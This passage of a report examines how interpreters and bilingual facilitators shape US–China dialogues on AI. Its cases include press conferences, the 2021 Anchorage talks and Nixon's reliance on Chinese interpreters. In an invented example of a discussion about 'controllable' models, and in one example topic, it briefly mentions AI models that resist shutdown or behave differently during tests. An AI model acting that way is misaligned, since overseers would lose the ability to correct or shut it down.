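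The 92% covers only changes that Xu and Liang judged to be ideological or to depart from the original evaluation, not everything the interpreter did. It also comes from one interpreter, Zhang Lu, who worked at all six events. But Liu (2025), in *Interpreters as Spin Doctors*, examined the press conferences from 2007 to 2023 and likewise found that interpreters softened critical questions. They changed words, background information and the form of the question, which made the questions easier for the premier to answer.

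Interpreters also change the premier's answers. Pan and Wang compared five press conferences from the 1990s with five from 2013 to 2017. Added hedges such as "I believe" rose from 25 to 35 per 10,000 English words, and softening verbs such as "may" and "could" rose from 46 to 59. When the premier said that some differences between China and the United States were still quite sharp, the interpreter said they "could be quite sharp".

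Pan and Wang link the increase to a change of thinking at the Foreign Ministry, where senior interpreters had begun to argue that official speeches should be easier for foreigners to accept. This is plausible, but one interpreter worked at four of the five later events, and the premiers were different too, so some of the increase may come from individual habits.

Other changes make statements stronger. Interpreters often translated *yao* as "will" even where it meant "need to". Xu and Liang found 175 instances of "we will" in the English versions of the premier's answers, of which only 38 were literal translations. In the rest, the interpreter had added "we", "will" or both, or replaced another verb. *A corpus-based study of the shifts of evidentiality* (2026) reports that simultaneous interpreters at the foreign minister's press conferences from 2020 to 2022 also made his statements sound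 more certain and committed.

These interpreters softened criticism of their government, and made its representatives sound more tactful in some places and more determined in others. An American at an official AI dialogue may therefore hear a promise where none was made. If a Chinese official says that testing *yao* improve, and the interpreter says "we will improve testing", the American should ask whether this is a commitment.

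### Interpreters who don't work for a government

Some freelance interpreters, like state employees, soften what speakers say. In *The Speaker Is Being Impolite. How Is the Interpreter Interpreting That?*, Wang (2025) asked 18 freelance conference interpreters to interpret a speech by the British politician Nigel Farage into Chinese. They all interpreted simultaneously, over Zoom, and imagined that visiting Chinese officials were listening. Farage gave the speech in the European Parliament just after the Brexit referendum, and some of the interpreters found it insulting.

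The interpreters toned down most of the rude remarks and seldom strengthened any. In interviews afterwards, they said they had softened remarks deliberately, but that their omissions and mistakes were unavoidable. More experienced interpreters stayed closer to the original, though only seven of the 18 had more than five years' experience. Farage spoke at about 108 words a minute, no faster than the UN recommends, so his speed is unlikely to explain most of the softening.

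Wang also reviews two studies of real debates in the European Parliament. In one, interpreters working from English into French and Dutch kept the full force of 62% of the insults. In the other, interpreters working into Polish kept the full force of only 23%, toned down 62% and removed another 10%. The researchers classified insults differently, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the interpreters.

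Wang's freelancers had no government to protect, which suggests that many interpreters soften rudeness because they find it uncomfortable or think it will do harm. An employer may have more influence on which side benefits, but this is uncertain because interpreters can favour their own country without being told to. *Interpreters’ Ideological Positioning through Evaluative Language in Conference Interpreting* (Gao, 2020) reports signs of this among simultaneous interpreters at a World Economic Forum meeting in China.

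Unlike a press conference or parliamentary debate, a closed AI dialogue has no public audience, and a participant who gets an odd answer can repeat the question. Both differences should reduce the interpreter's influence on tone, but nobody seems to have studied that influence in such a meeting.

### Was the "75% safety level" a joke?

The Chinese official's remarks about a "75% safety level" and one dead American may have been a joke, a provocation or a real view about acceptable risk. The former US official who told the story to DefenseScoop called the exchange "pretty contentious" and could recall the words only approximately. The account doesn't indicate whether interpreting affected the tone.

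If the official was speaking Chinese, the Americans may have heard a dry joke in an interpreter's level voice. If he was speaking English, no interpreter was involved, but people often find irony difficult in a second language, and their intonation can hide it. He may also have kept a completely straight face, in which case his Chinese colleagues might not have known he was joking either.

An interpreter in this position should translate the words and convey the speaker's tone, without adding "he is joking". If that guess were wrong, the Americans would laugh off a serious proposal. The Americans could have asked, "Are you proposing 75% as the standard for both countries?" A yes or no would have clarified China's proposal, even if the remark about the dead American remained unclear.

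### The Anchorage talks

On 18 March 2021, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan met the senior Chinese diplomat Yang Jiechi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Anchorage, Alaska. The opening statements turned into a long public quarrel. VICE's *What the American Interpreter Got Wrong at Tense US-China Talks in Alaska* lists seven mistakes by the American interpreter and suggests that they may have made the confrontation worse. These are four of them:

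| American speaker | Chinese rendering, translated back | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not seek conflict, but we welcome stiff competition" | "We will obviously face competition between us" | The reassurance is gone |
| China's actions "threaten the rules-based order" | They "cause harm to the interests of the world" | The accusation is broader |
| Allies feel "deep satisfaction" that the United States is back | They feel "deep dissatisfaction" and are "very happy" | The sentence contradicts itself |
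| The Americans will speak "frankly, directly, and with clarity" | Left out | The Americans sound less blunt |

These are errors, and losing "we do not seek conflict" was a serious one. But not all of them make the Americans sound more aggressive, and they probably did little to provoke Yang. He speaks fluent English and used to be a translator, so he had understood Blinken and Sullivan before the interpreter began.

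The two sides also had plenty to quarrel about. In the transcript of Blinken and Sullivan's *Joint Summit Remarks* (2021), Blinken raises Xinjiang, Hong Kong, Taiwan and cyberattacks within minutes. Wang Yi complained that the United States had announced new sanctions the day before his delegation left home. Yang did object to the Americans' "tone" and accused them of wanting to speak "from a position of strength", a phrase that neither Blinken nor Sullivan had used in the opening statements. The mistakes are more likely to have affected people who heard only the Chinese, such as viewers in China.

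The Chinese interpreter, Zhang Jing, had a harder job because Yang spoke for about 15 minutes before letting her begin. According to VICE, she made one obvious mistranslation, replacing Yang's reference to the "slaughter" of Black Americans with a mention of Black Lives Matter. Sixth Tone's *When Diplomacy Is Lost in Translation* gives another example of softening, in which Yang's colloquial jab, roughly "we Chinese aren't buying it", became "this is not the way to deal with the Chinese people". The English was still hostile, so his mood must have been clear to the Americans.

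Caixin's *Star Interpreter at Alaska Talks Graces Front Row of China Diplomacy* (2021) reported that a video of Zhang at work went viral in China. Viewers admired her composure and fluency, but their praise is little evidence of her accuracy.

### May an interpreter soften an insult?

Traditionally, interpreters are not supposed to change the tone. Pan and Wang quote a former head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's interpreting office, who wrote in 1984 that interpreters must transmit a speaker's remarks faithfully whether or not they agree with them. If a Chinese official is furious about an American proposal, the Americans need to know before they base the rest of the meeting on it. The official may also have chosen an insult carefully, perhaps on instructions, and an interpreter who removes it overrules the speaker without telling anyone. Softening is also risky at a US–China AI dialogue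 because many of the Chinese participants understand English. They will notice the change and may stop trusting the interpreter.

Interpreters may also soften a message to protect themselves. In 1793, a British mission brought the Chinese emperor a letter in which King George III proposed friendly relations between equals. According to research that Sixth Tone describes, the translator, probably a Jesuit living in Beijing, turned this into a humble request to pay tribute. A foreign missionary had good reason not to offend the emperor, who then replied to the altered letter.

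One argument for mediation is that a literal translation can be ruder than the original. A phrase that is ordinary in one language may be shocking in the other, and a word like *weishe* for "deterrence" can sound like a threat that the speaker never made. Another head of the same Foreign Ministry office argued in 2004 that foreigners found Chinese speeches full of overstatement and clichés, and that an interpreter who did nothing about this had not done the job properly. A more practical argument is that people sometimes say things in anger that they quickly regret, and softening one adjective may save a meeting that took a year to arrange.

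Defenders of fidelity can accept that a phrase that is mild in Chinese should be mild in English, even if the translation is less literal, because that is accurate translation and not softening. The disagreement is about remarks that are rude in both languages. The argument for softening them to save the meeting is weaker than it looks, because the interpreter has to guess within seconds whether the speaker will regret the remark. The speaker can also apologise, but an apology makes no sense to listeners who never heard the insult.

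Fidelity therefore seems the better rule for AI dialogues. When working consecutively, an interpreter who suspects that a remark is harsher than the speaker intended can also ask, "This will sound very strong in English. Is that what you want?" and let the speaker decide. An interpreter in a booth has no time to ask, so they should keep the strength of the words but need not imitate the shouting.

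Jokes need slightly different treatment, because a faithful translation of a pun is usually meaningless. The interpreter can say that the speaker is playing on two words that sound alike, and explain them briefly if there is time. This adds something the speaker didn't say, but the listeners can tell that it comes from the interpreter. Inventing a different joke would get a better laugh but give the listeners a false idea of what the speaker said.

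### What speakers can do

Speakers can do more about tone than interpreters can, because they know what they mean. The American with "some concerns" could say, "I think this result is probably wrong, and I am asking you to run the test again before we publish." This wording is harder to weaken by accident and no ruder. The two sides could also agree beforehand on a few labels for how serious a criticism is, such as a question (*yiwen*, 疑问), a worry (*danyou*, 担忧) and an objection (*fandui*, 反对), so interpreters always use the same words.

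Before the meeting, speakers can tell the interpreter which passages should sound blunt and which conciliatory. They should say "I" for a personal opinion and name their institution or government when they speak for it. Chinese speakers in particular can help by stating the subject of such sentences.

Humour is safest when it doesn't depend on the interpreter. After his long speech in Anchorage, Yang said in English that it was a test for the interpreter, and Blinken replied that she should get a raise. Everyone who spoke English could laugh at once, and Reuters' *Quips on translators offer brief moment of levity in China-U.S. talks* describes the exchange as a rare light moment. Jokes about accidents, casualties or which country will lose control of its AI first are probably best left to people who know each other well.

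Speakers who know both languages can correct the interpreter. When Zhang said that opinion polls showed wide support for China's leaders, Yang interrupted her in Chinese, and she then specified that the polls were conducted in the United States. Without this small correction, the Americans would have missed his point.

A speaker who doesn't know the other language can still watch the listeners for signs of a poor translation. In 1946, Mao Zedong told the American journalist Anna Louise Strong that the atomic bomb was a "paper tiger". His interpreter chose the more familiar word "scarecrow". Strong barely reacted, so Mao stopped and asked what she had understood. She said it was something people put in fields to scare birds. Mao said "No" in English and gave her the words "paper tiger" himself.

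## What can a bilingual facilitator do that an interpreter cannot?

Unlike an interpreter, a bilingual facilitator can pause the discussion when two researchers use the same word differently, ask each of them what they mean, and then resume it. This gives the facilitator considerable power, and most objections to the role are about that power.

### What the interpreters' code rules out

The *Code of professional ethics* (2014, amended 2018) of the International Association of Conference Interpreters (AIIC) forbids members hired to interpret at a conference from performing any other duty there. It does not mention steering a debate, but chairing a session or proposing a compromise is clearly another duty. The code has no clause on accuracy or neutrality. AIIC now lists it with a date of August 2023, so the wording may have changed. The *Code of Professional Conduct* of ITI, a British professional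 body, forbids members from materially altering or omitting any of the meaning.

Interpreters can ask a speaker what a word means, but they cannot ask the other side whether it uses the word the same way. The table gives some other differences.

| Situation | Interpreter | Bilingual facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| Two people agree surprisingly quickly | Renders both statements | Can ask each of them to describe what they have agreed to |
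| One side has been silent for half an hour | Has nothing to render | Can ask, in that side's language, whether anybody wants to speak |
| The discussion has left the agenda | Renders the digression | Can bring people back |

AIIC members also promise strict secrecy about closed meetings and may not profit from confidential information they learn there. A facilitator could be an AI researcher who hopes to use ideas from the meeting in their own work, as the Chatham House Rule allows. A convener who wants the stricter standard should put it in the facilitator's contract.

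### Content observations

The literature on unofficial diplomacy has a name for pointing out that people are talking past each other. Kelman and Cohen (1976), in *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, listed three kinds of contribution that an outsider can make to talks between adversaries, and Guest and colleagues adapted them for AI dialogues:

- A theoretical input is a concept or finding that may help, such as a summary of research on whether AI models behave differently during tests.
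- A content observation interprets what participants are saying. The facilitator might point out that one side uses "incident" only for accidents and the other also uses it for attacks.
- A process observation is about how the meeting is going. For example, the Chinese participants may have answered questions all morning without asking any.

Guest and colleagues describe a process observation by Jones, an experienced organiser of Track II talks. Two groups were stuck because each thought its own country's politics were messy and the other's orderly, so each expected the other to move first. Jones broke the deadlock by pointing this out. Even a perfect translation of what each group said might not have helped.

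A facilitator who speaks only English can make all three kinds of contribution, but hears half the discussion through the interpreter. If the interpreter has been translating *anquan* as "safety", that facilitator cannot tell that the Chinese speaker may have meant "security". A bilingual facilitator hears both the Chinese word and the American's reply to its translation, and can make content observations about the words themselves.

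It is less clear how well such observations work. Rouhana (2000), in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, complained that organisers of these workshops rarely described what they did in enough detail for others to repeat or test it. Often they did not even make clear how active the facilitator had been.

### An invented disagreement about "controllable"

The following invented exchange shows the steps. Six American and six Chinese researchers are discussing what companies should do before they release a new model. A bilingual facilitator chairs the discussion, and interpreters in a booth translate as people speak.

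A Chinese researcher says 模型发布前必须可控 (*moxing fabu qian bixu kekong*), which the interpreter correctly translates as "Models must be controllable before release." An American replies that nobody could release anything, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced model is controllable. The Chinese researcher takes this as a defence of releasing uncontrolled models and says that American companies put profit first.

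1. The facilitator remembers that the Chinese researcher had earlier given an emergency shutdown as an example of *kekong*. The American seems to be asking for more than that.
2. The facilitator stops the discussion and explains, in both languages, that they want to check one word and that nobody has to change their position.
3. Switching to Chinese, the facilitator asks 您说的可控，具体要做到什么？ ("When you say controllable, what exactly has to be possible?"). This is an open question, so it does not suggest an answer. The researcher says that the company must be able to shut the model down within a minute.
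4. The facilitator repeats this in Chinese, gets a yes, and then restates it in English.
5. The facilitator asks the American the same question in English. The American wants evidence that the model would not try to prevent a shutdown. The facilitator checks this too and restates it in Chinese.
6. The facilitator describes a case. A company can shut its model down within a minute but has no idea whether the model would resist. May it release the model? The Chinese researcher says yes. The American says only to a few hundred testers.
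7. The facilitator puts two phrases on the screen, "can be shut down" (可以关停, *keyi guanting*) and "does not resist shutdown" (不抗拒关停, *bu kangju guanting*). They ask everyone to use these instead of "controllable" and return to the agenda.

The remark about profit came from a misunderstanding. With that cleared up, the two researchers can discuss their disagreement over what evidence a company needs.

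All this might take five minutes per word. Twelve words would take an hour of a 90-minute session, so the facilitator should save it for words that a decision depends on. The interpreters can help by sending the facilitator a note when they suspect a misunderstanding. This seems compatible with AIIC's code, because the facilitator still decides what to do.

### Could everyone just speak English?

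The simplest alternative is to hold the meeting in English and invite people who speak it well. Nobody has to wait for an interpreter, and the organiser saves the cost of hiring one. But an organiser who looks for fluent speakers will tend to find people with foreign contacts. In China this probably favours academics who have studied abroad over engineers, officers and officials who have spent their careers at home. Those who stayed at home may be the people the Americans have the fewest other chances to meet.

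Chinese experts may say less in English than they would in Chinese. In a lively discussion, the next speaker often starts within a second of the last one finishing, so somebody who needs three seconds to put together an English sentence will keep missing the chance to speak. They may also make a simpler point than the one they had in mind, without the Americans knowing. A facilitator can reduce the missed turns by keeping a list of people who want to speak, but the oversimplification is harder to solve without letting people use their own language.

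The School for Peace runs encounters between Jews and Palestinians in Israel. In its course announcement, *Simultaneous Translators Training*, it rejects meetings in a single language. It says that speaking only Hebrew marginalises the Palestinians, and that speaking only English limits what both sides can express, often the Palestinians more. This is practitioners' experience from an advertisement for a translators' course, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

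Shepherd, who watched Jewish and Arab pupils in Israel share lessons in a foreign language, explains that Hebrew or Arabic would have put one group at a disadvantage. English is neither group's own language. In a US–China dialogue, however, it is the Americans' own language, so using it is closer to using Hebrew with those pupils and may put the Chinese participants at a disadvantage.

A compromise is to hold the discussion in English but let people switch to Chinese for difficult points. If all the Chinese participants understand English, the facilitator only has to restate the Chinese contributions for the Americans. Suppose a tenth of the original speech is in Chinese and each restatement takes as long as the original. A 90-minute session then has room for about 82 minutes of original speech. This only works if people speak Chinese for a few sentences at a time. If they start giving long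 answers in Chinese, the meeting needs interpreters.

Participants might not speak Chinese unless somebody makes it feel normal. *Talking through Difference* (Tuv, 2018) describes a School for Peace facilitator called Adel who speaks in Arabic and then in Hebrew at every stage of the group's work, "to open a hatch" for anyone who wants to speak Arabic. A facilitator of an AI dialogue could open each session in Chinese and English for the same reason.

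### When a participant helps out

In many meetings, a participant who speaks both languages helps when somebody can't find a word. This is free and quick, and an AI researcher may know a technical term that the interpreter doesn't. At meetings of Israeli peace activists and Palestinian visitors, Tuv saw one bilingual participant translate while others offered words to correct or complete the translation.

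Relying on a helper to translate works less well when the helper also wants to take part. At a film discussion that Tuv attended, the designated translator, Amin, made his own comment in Hebrew, and somebody joked that he was not translating himself. He then stumbled through the comment in Arabic, because he had taken notes on everyone's words except his own. A Chinese researcher whispering a translation to a colleague would have the same trouble following the argument and preparing a reply.

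A helper's opinions can also affect how they interpret. A researcher who thinks a colleague's proposal is foolish may make it sound more sensible, perhaps without meaning to. The person being helped also comes to depend on the helper. DemocracyNext's *Join the Conversation* describes a Turkish-speaking member of a citizens' assembly in Luxembourg whose husband interpreted, and who stayed in the French-speaking groups. In an AI dialogue, someone who relies on one colleague could not easily join a working group without that colleague.

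Bilingual participants are more useful as checkers. After restating an important point, the facilitator can ask one bilingual person from each side whether anything is missing. Gile's classroom experiment suggests that they will not catch everything, but one sentence is much easier to check than a whole speech.

### Facilitating between Jews and Palestinians

The most detailed evidence on bilingual facilitators comes from the School for Peace in Wahat al-Salam – Neve Shalom, a village in Israel where Jewish and Palestinian families have chosen to live together. Tuv did 17 months of fieldwork there.

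Most of the Palestinian facilitators whom Tuv describes also translated when a group had no separate translator. One facilitator, Adel, warned trainees that this was difficult because participants accused him of translating wrongly, leaving things out or "stirring", and because he had to listen closely enough to translate at any moment while also facilitating. He also told them not to slip into being the translator, because it was "a very tempting position with a lot of power".

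In a course for literature teachers from Israel and the West Bank, neither group understood the other's language, so the organisers used a Jewish Israeli facilitator, a Palestinian facilitator from a partner organisation, and a third person who only translated. This is probably the best model for a US–China dialogue in which some participants on each side need an interpreter.

Even there, a guest lecturer who spoke both languages sometimes switched to Arabic herself or replaced the translator's words, and complained, "I'm in a situation where I hear myself twice". The group eventually went back to the usual arrangement so that the lecture would flow. A Chinese professor with excellent English may also switch languages or correct the interpreter, so the facilitator should ask beforehand whether the professor wants an interpreter and then keep to the answer.

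Equipment can also make it harder to switch languages. Tuv attended a conference with simultaneous interpreting where many Hebrew speakers had not picked up headsets, because most of the speeches were in Hebrew. When a speaker from Gaza asked whether to use Hebrew or Arabic, one Jewish villager called out for Arabic, and much of the audience grumbled and went to fetch headsets. At an AI dialogue, the Americans should have headsets within reach before anyone speaks Chinese.

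Even with a bilingual facilitator, a discussion can take place mostly in one language. *Facing Turbulent Winds* (Zak, Amer and Silberberg, 2026) reports on three years of training for about 20 teachers at a Jewish–Palestinian primary school. One facilitator was Jewish and the other Palestinian, and most of the handouts were in both Hebrew and Arabic. Yet most of the training took place in Hebrew, because only the Palestinian teachers were fluent in both languages. They used Arabic mainly in their separate meetings. A US–China dialogue could similarly take place mostly in English if every Chinese participant speaks some English and no American speaks Chinese.

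In the same training, the facilitators did something that no interpreter could have done. At the first meeting after the Hamas attack of October 2023, the Jewish teachers talked about their fear while the Palestinian teachers said nothing. After about 20 minutes, the facilitators told the Palestinian teachers that they did not have to speak but could explain their silence if they wished. The Palestinian teachers said they were afraid to speak Arabic in public and that the authorities were questioning or suspending Palestinian citizens. The Jewish teachers admitted that they had taken the silence for support of the attack. Americans could also misread silence from Chinese participants, which might mean disagreement, a lack of authority to answer, or trouble finding the English words.

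This evidence comes from an anthropologist's observations and practitioners' own accounts, and nobody compared these groups with similar ones that had a different kind of facilitator. The School for Peace also mainly aims to make participants aware of the conflict and their own part in it. A US–China dialogue on AI has a more practical aim, and its participants are not living through a war with each other. The practical problems with translation don't depend on the subject, so they seem likely to arise there too, but the emotional dynamics may not.

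### When translators intervene

The sociologist Nicole Doerr spent about ten years observing multilingual groups of activists and residents in Europe and the United States. According to Levine (2018), in *Review of Political Translation*, Doerr noticed early on that meetings with translation seemed fairer and more thoughtful than meetings that needed none. forum.lu's *Multilingual Deliberative Democracy* reports a weaker conclusion from the same line of research, that using several languages did not affect the quality of discussion, though even this would be good news for AI dialogues.

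Doerr's explanation is that the translators did more than translate. They avoided taking positions on the issues, but intervened when others would not listen to the people they served. At one activists' meeting in Paris, they went on strike to get more immigrants added to the list of speakers, and the organisers soon gave in. Doerr calls this kind of intervention political translation, which the University of Copenhagen (2018) distinguishes from linguistic translation. Somebody who doesn't translate between languages can also do it.

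A bilingual facilitator can abuse the role. In a Californian city that Doerr studied, bilingual elected officials used their position to interrupt and marginalise residents, especially those who spoke Spanish. A community group then held its own forums, where volunteer translators prepared the officials beforehand and insisted that they answer residents' questions. The city council later made some concessions. Language skills were useful in both cases, but the officials were pursuing their own interests, while the volunteers were there to help the residents.

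This supports giving somebody the authority to intervene, but it does not show that translation itself makes a meeting fairer. The multilingual meetings may have differed in other ways, for example by attracting people who already cared about inclusion. Political translators also side openly with whoever has less power, and it is not obvious who that is when American and Chinese experts meet. A Chinese participant who struggles with English may have far more influence at home than the American across the table. A facilitator should therefore protect anyone who has trouble following or speaking, rather than advocate for one delegation.

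### Citizens who don't share a language

A week before the 2009 European Parliament elections, the organisers of the EuroPolis experiment brought together ordinary EU citizens, aiming for a representative sample. Participants received briefing materials, questioned politicians and experts about immigration and climate change, and discussed these subjects in small groups. Each group had speakers of two or three languages, a moderator and interpretation. According to forum.lu, people were able to debate across languages.

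This is encouraging for ordinary interpreting with a moderator, but it does not show what a moderator gains by speaking both languages. Citizens discussing immigration also use fewer technical terms than AI researchers, but they usually have less practice at international meetings, so they may find an interpreted discussion harder.

Belgium's national citizens' assemblies come closer to testing the role of a bilingual facilitator. According to DemocracyNext's *Randomly selected people find common cause in 24 languages*, their facilitators switch easily between French and Dutch, and interpreters work only during presentations. But most tables use one language, and many Belgians understand both, whereas few Americans at an AI dialogue could follow a facilitator who switched to Chinese.

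*Equal Partners in Dialogue*, a study of the EuroPolis discussions, distinguishes equal contribution (how much each person says) from equal consideration (whether others take their arguments seriously). A convener could measure both at an AI dialogue by having an observer note how long each person spoke and how often somebody replied to their point. If Chinese participants spoke as much as the Americans but got half as many such replies, the facilitator would have a problem that could not be seen from speaking time alone.

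### Who checks the facilitator?

The facilitator's restatement may become the version that everybody remembers. A facilitator who dislikes a proposal can make it sound vague, or restate two positions so that they seem closer than they are. Adel's warning and the case of the Californian officials suggest this danger is real. The best safeguard is for the speaker to confirm the restatement in their own language before anyone replies, which is also the quickest step. For anything that may end up in a joint statement, the facilitator should also show the restatement on screen in both languages.

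A speaker may confirm a facilitator's summary even when it is wrong, perhaps out of deference to a famous facilitator or because they are tired and want a break. Asking "What did I miss?" instead of "Is that right?" makes it easier for them to object.

Participants who speak only one language also have reason to worry about what the facilitator says in the other. When the facilitator speaks Chinese to the Chinese side, an American who doesn't know the language can't tell whether the facilitator is clarifying a word or suggesting a negotiating position. If there is a booth, the interpreters should keep interpreting during these exchanges so that the Americans hear everything almost immediately. Without a booth, the facilitator can announce each question in English before asking it in Chinese, and pause after each answer for an English restatement. Nobody can check private conversations in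 the corridor this way, whether they are in Chinese or English.

Fatigue is a strong reason not to have one person both facilitate and interpret. AIIC's members generally do not work alone in a booth, and an interpreter in one of Russell's mock trials began making many more mistakes after half an hour. A facilitator who also interprets has to remember the last speaker's words while deciding who should speak next, which nobody can do well for a whole day. A bilingual facilitator should therefore restate a few important points and leave continuous interpreting to others, so hiring one rarely saves the cost of interpreters unless nearly everyone shares a language.

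Finally, speaking a participant's language can look like taking their side. An American who hears the facilitator joking in Chinese may feel left out, and a Chinese participant may feel the same if the facilitator always summarises in English first. The facilitator can alternate which language comes first and ask both sides the same questions, as in the example about "controllable". Guest and colleagues also pass on advice from Track II handbooks that facilitators should be open about why they took the role, because people lose trust if they find out later. A facilitator who works for a convener should say so at the start.

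### One facilitator from each side

A pair of facilitators, one American and one Chinese, can address some of these objections. Each can check the other's restatements, and they can take turns so that neither has to concentrate for the whole day. If the American facilitator stops a Chinese speaker, the Chinese facilitator can confirm that the remark was ambiguous. Participants may also find it easier to complain to someone from their own side.

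Such pairs need practice. In 2025, the School for Peace trained 12 Palestinians and 12 Jews as facilitators in an 80-hour course. They led discussions in pairs and afterwards analysed when they had intervened, how they had divided the work and what role language had played. The school's *Palestinian–Jewish Dialogue Facilitators’ Training 2025 Summary* reports that partial translation and unequal access to the discussion became major topics in the course. Two AI experts who first meet on the morning of a dialogue are unlikely to work together as smoothly.

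Two facilitators can also be less equal than they appear. In the School for Peace groups, the Palestinian facilitator usually did the translating. The same may happen at an AI dialogue if only the Chinese facilitator speaks both languages. The Chinese facilitator would do most of the language work while the American led the discussion, and the American could not check any of that work. Both should be bilingual to check each other. If the conveners can find only one suitable bilingual facilitator, it would be better to hire interpreters for the other to rely on.

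Two facilitators can divide the work by having one lead the session while the other listens for words that the two sides use differently. They swap roles after each break. If they disagree about what a speaker meant, they should ask the speaker rather than settle it between themselves.

Conveners also need to test whether candidates can do this, because fluent conversation doesn't reliably show it. A candidate could listen to two minutes of technical argument in Chinese, restate it in English, and then do the same in the other direction. An AI researcher from each side could judge whether the restatements kept the claim and its qualifiers. A second test might use a short recorded argument in which two people use the same word to mean different things. A candidate who restates both positions well but doesn't notice the difference in meaning would probably make a better interpreter than facilitator.

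## Who supplies and pays for the interpreters, and does it matter?

In official talks, each government normally brings its own interpreters. Conveners of unofficial dialogues have more options, from hiring one independent team to using a professor's students, and they rarely publish which they chose. The choice affects who can catch interpreting mistakes and who might repeat what they heard to others.

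### How governments do it

When American and Chinese delegations meet, the American interpreter usually puts the American officials' words into Chinese, and the Chinese interpreter puts the Chinese officials' words into English. The opening statements in Anchorage in 2021 worked this way, so the mistakes in the Chinese version of Blinken's and Sullivan's remarks came from an interpreter on the American side.

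Under this division of labour, interpreters often work into a foreign language, although conference interpreters generally prefer to work into their native one. The American interpreter's Chinese may sound less natural than a Chinese colleague's would. But the interpreter will understand the English fully, may have read the briefing papers, and can ask the official beforehand why a text uses "judgment" rather than "control". Neither government can accuse the other of distorting its words. While one interpreter is talking, the other can listen for errors.

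Neither government appears to have announced who interpreted at the AI talks in Geneva in 2024 or New York in 2026. Presumably, both governments followed the usual practice.

### Why Nixon and Kissinger used China's interpreters

The best-known exception comes from the talks that reopened US–China relations. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, met the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, in July and October 1971, and Nixon visited China in February 1972. Burr (2002), in *Negotiating U.S.-Chinese Rapprochement*, explains that Kissinger refused to use State Department translators because he feared leaks outside the White House.

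The participant lists for three meetings show interpreters only on the Chinese side. The State Department's *Memoranda of Conversation, Beijing, October 20, 1971* (1971) lists two interpreters with Zhou, Tang Wensheng and Ji Chaozhu, and none among the seven Americans. The same two were the only interpreters at another Kissinger–Zhou meeting, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972) lists Tang as the only interpreter when Nixon met Mao Zedong.

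Nixon gave Zhou his reasons the next day. In the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation between Richard Nixon and Zhou Enlai* (1972), he complains that the State Department "leaks like a sieve". Kissinger's two trips had produced more than 500 pages of transcript, which Nixon had shown to almost nobody. Secretary of State William Rogers, who was travelling with him, had received only a sanitised version. A State Department interpreter would have heard what Nixon was keeping from Rogers.

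Nixon had three American interpreters with him in Beijing, as the senior one, Chas Freeman, recalled in ADST's oral history *The interpreter who said to no to President Nixon* (2013). On the first evening an aide ordered Freeman to interpret Nixon's banquet toast and insisted there was no written text. Freeman had written the first draft and knew that somebody had since added lines of Mao's poetry. He had never interpreted outside a classroom, and he refused to improvise Mao's verse back into Chinese in front of China's leaders. The aide then took the text out of his pocket and gave it to the Chinese side. Ji interpreted the toast after checking several points with Freeman, and Nixon apologised to Freeman two days later.

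Employing its own interpreter is of limited use to a delegation that won't share its papers. President Nixon's interpreter had more trouble getting the text than the Chinese did. Freeman thought that Nixon liked to appear to be speaking without notes, and also preferred the other side's interpreters because they would not leak to the American press or Congress.

### What the Americans risked

On 22 February, Nixon gave Zhou five principles on Taiwan, including that the United States had not supported and would not support any movement for Taiwan's independence. In Chinese, "not support" is *bu zhichi* (不支持) and "oppose" is *fandui* (反对). An interpreter who said *fandui* would have turned a promise to stay out of the matter into a promise to resist independence. There is no sign that this happened, but no American interpreter was present to catch such an error.

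Zhou knew some English and checked the interpreting himself. In October 1971, when Tang had trouble with the words "common ground", Zhou remarked that the interpreters might not be accurate and warned Kissinger that a wrong interpretation would reach the President through the American stenographers. Later, while they were discussing what the visitors might like to see in Beijing, Zhou said that the two sides were equals, and the interpreter added "on this matter". Zhou objected to the addition, which had reduced a claim about the two countries to a courtesy about sightseeing.

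These corrections suggest that Zhou wanted accurate interpreting, at least on points he cared about, but he might not have corrected a mistake in China's favour. Later readers can't easily check for such mistakes because, as Burr points out, the American records rely on the Chinese side's interpreting. If Tang or Ji changed the emphasis of something Zhou said, the transcript contains the changed version.

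John Tkacik, a retired American diplomat, is much harsher in a Taipei Times opinion article (2025). He quotes Kissinger telling the Chinese that "we will not use our interpreters but will rely on your interpreters". The White House would tell the press that John Holdridge, a member of Kissinger's staff, was there to check the interpreters' work. Kissinger called this a ruse to stop people at home from saying that the Americans had put themselves at China's mercy, and then admitted that they were doing so.

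Tkacik argues that the lack of an American interpreter hurt Kissinger from the start. At their first meeting, Zhou tried to find out whether Kissinger knew of a 1936 interview in which Mao had favoured independence for Taiwan, then a Japanese colony. Kissinger did not, and Tkacik believes that a trained interpreter would have. This is possible, but recognising an old interview is an adviser's job, and Kissinger could have brought a Taiwan specialist and still used Zhou's interpreters.

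When Vice Minister Qiao Guanhua proposed going through a communiqué sentence by sentence, with his own interpreter reading out the English, Kissinger asked for a Chinese copy so that an American interpreter could check it before the text became official. An AI dialogue that can afford only one team of interpreters could likewise have someone from each side compare the Chinese and English versions of any joint statement.

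### Four arrangements for unofficial dialogues

Conveners of an unofficial dialogue can supply interpreters in four main ways. The comparison below is a judgement based on how interpreters work, because nobody seems to have tested them against each other.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Trust | Confidentiality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side brings its own | Good, because each team knows its speakers and can check the other | Each side trusts its own team | More people hear everything, and each team may report home | Highest |
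| One convener hires a team | Good if both sides send papers | The other side has to trust the convener's choice | One contract covers the whole team | Medium |
| The host lends staff or students | Varies widely | The visitors depend on the host | The host's institution may learn what people said | Lowest |
| Both conveners choose and share a team | Good if both sides send papers | Each side can reject a candidate | One contract, with terms from both conveners | Medium, split between them |

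Students are cheaper than professionals and may know more machine learning. But few have practised interpreting for hours at a time, and a graduate student may be interpreting for their own thesis supervisor. If the supervisor says something unclear, the student may guess at the meaning rather than ask in front of foreign guests. Students are better suited to meals and excursions, where mistakes are easier to correct.

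One drawback of bringing one's own interpreters is that people sometimes worry more about leaks to their own side than about what the other side hears, as Nixon did. In the nuclear dialogue, Santoro and Gromoll describe Chinese participants who eventually felt free enough to contradict one another in front of the Americans. The two Chinese conveners were affiliated with the People's Liberation Army and the Foreign Ministry. A Chinese scholar who disagreed with official policy might have spoken more carefully if the interpreter came from one of those institutions. An American official who disagreed with the White House might be just as careful around an interpreter from the State Department.

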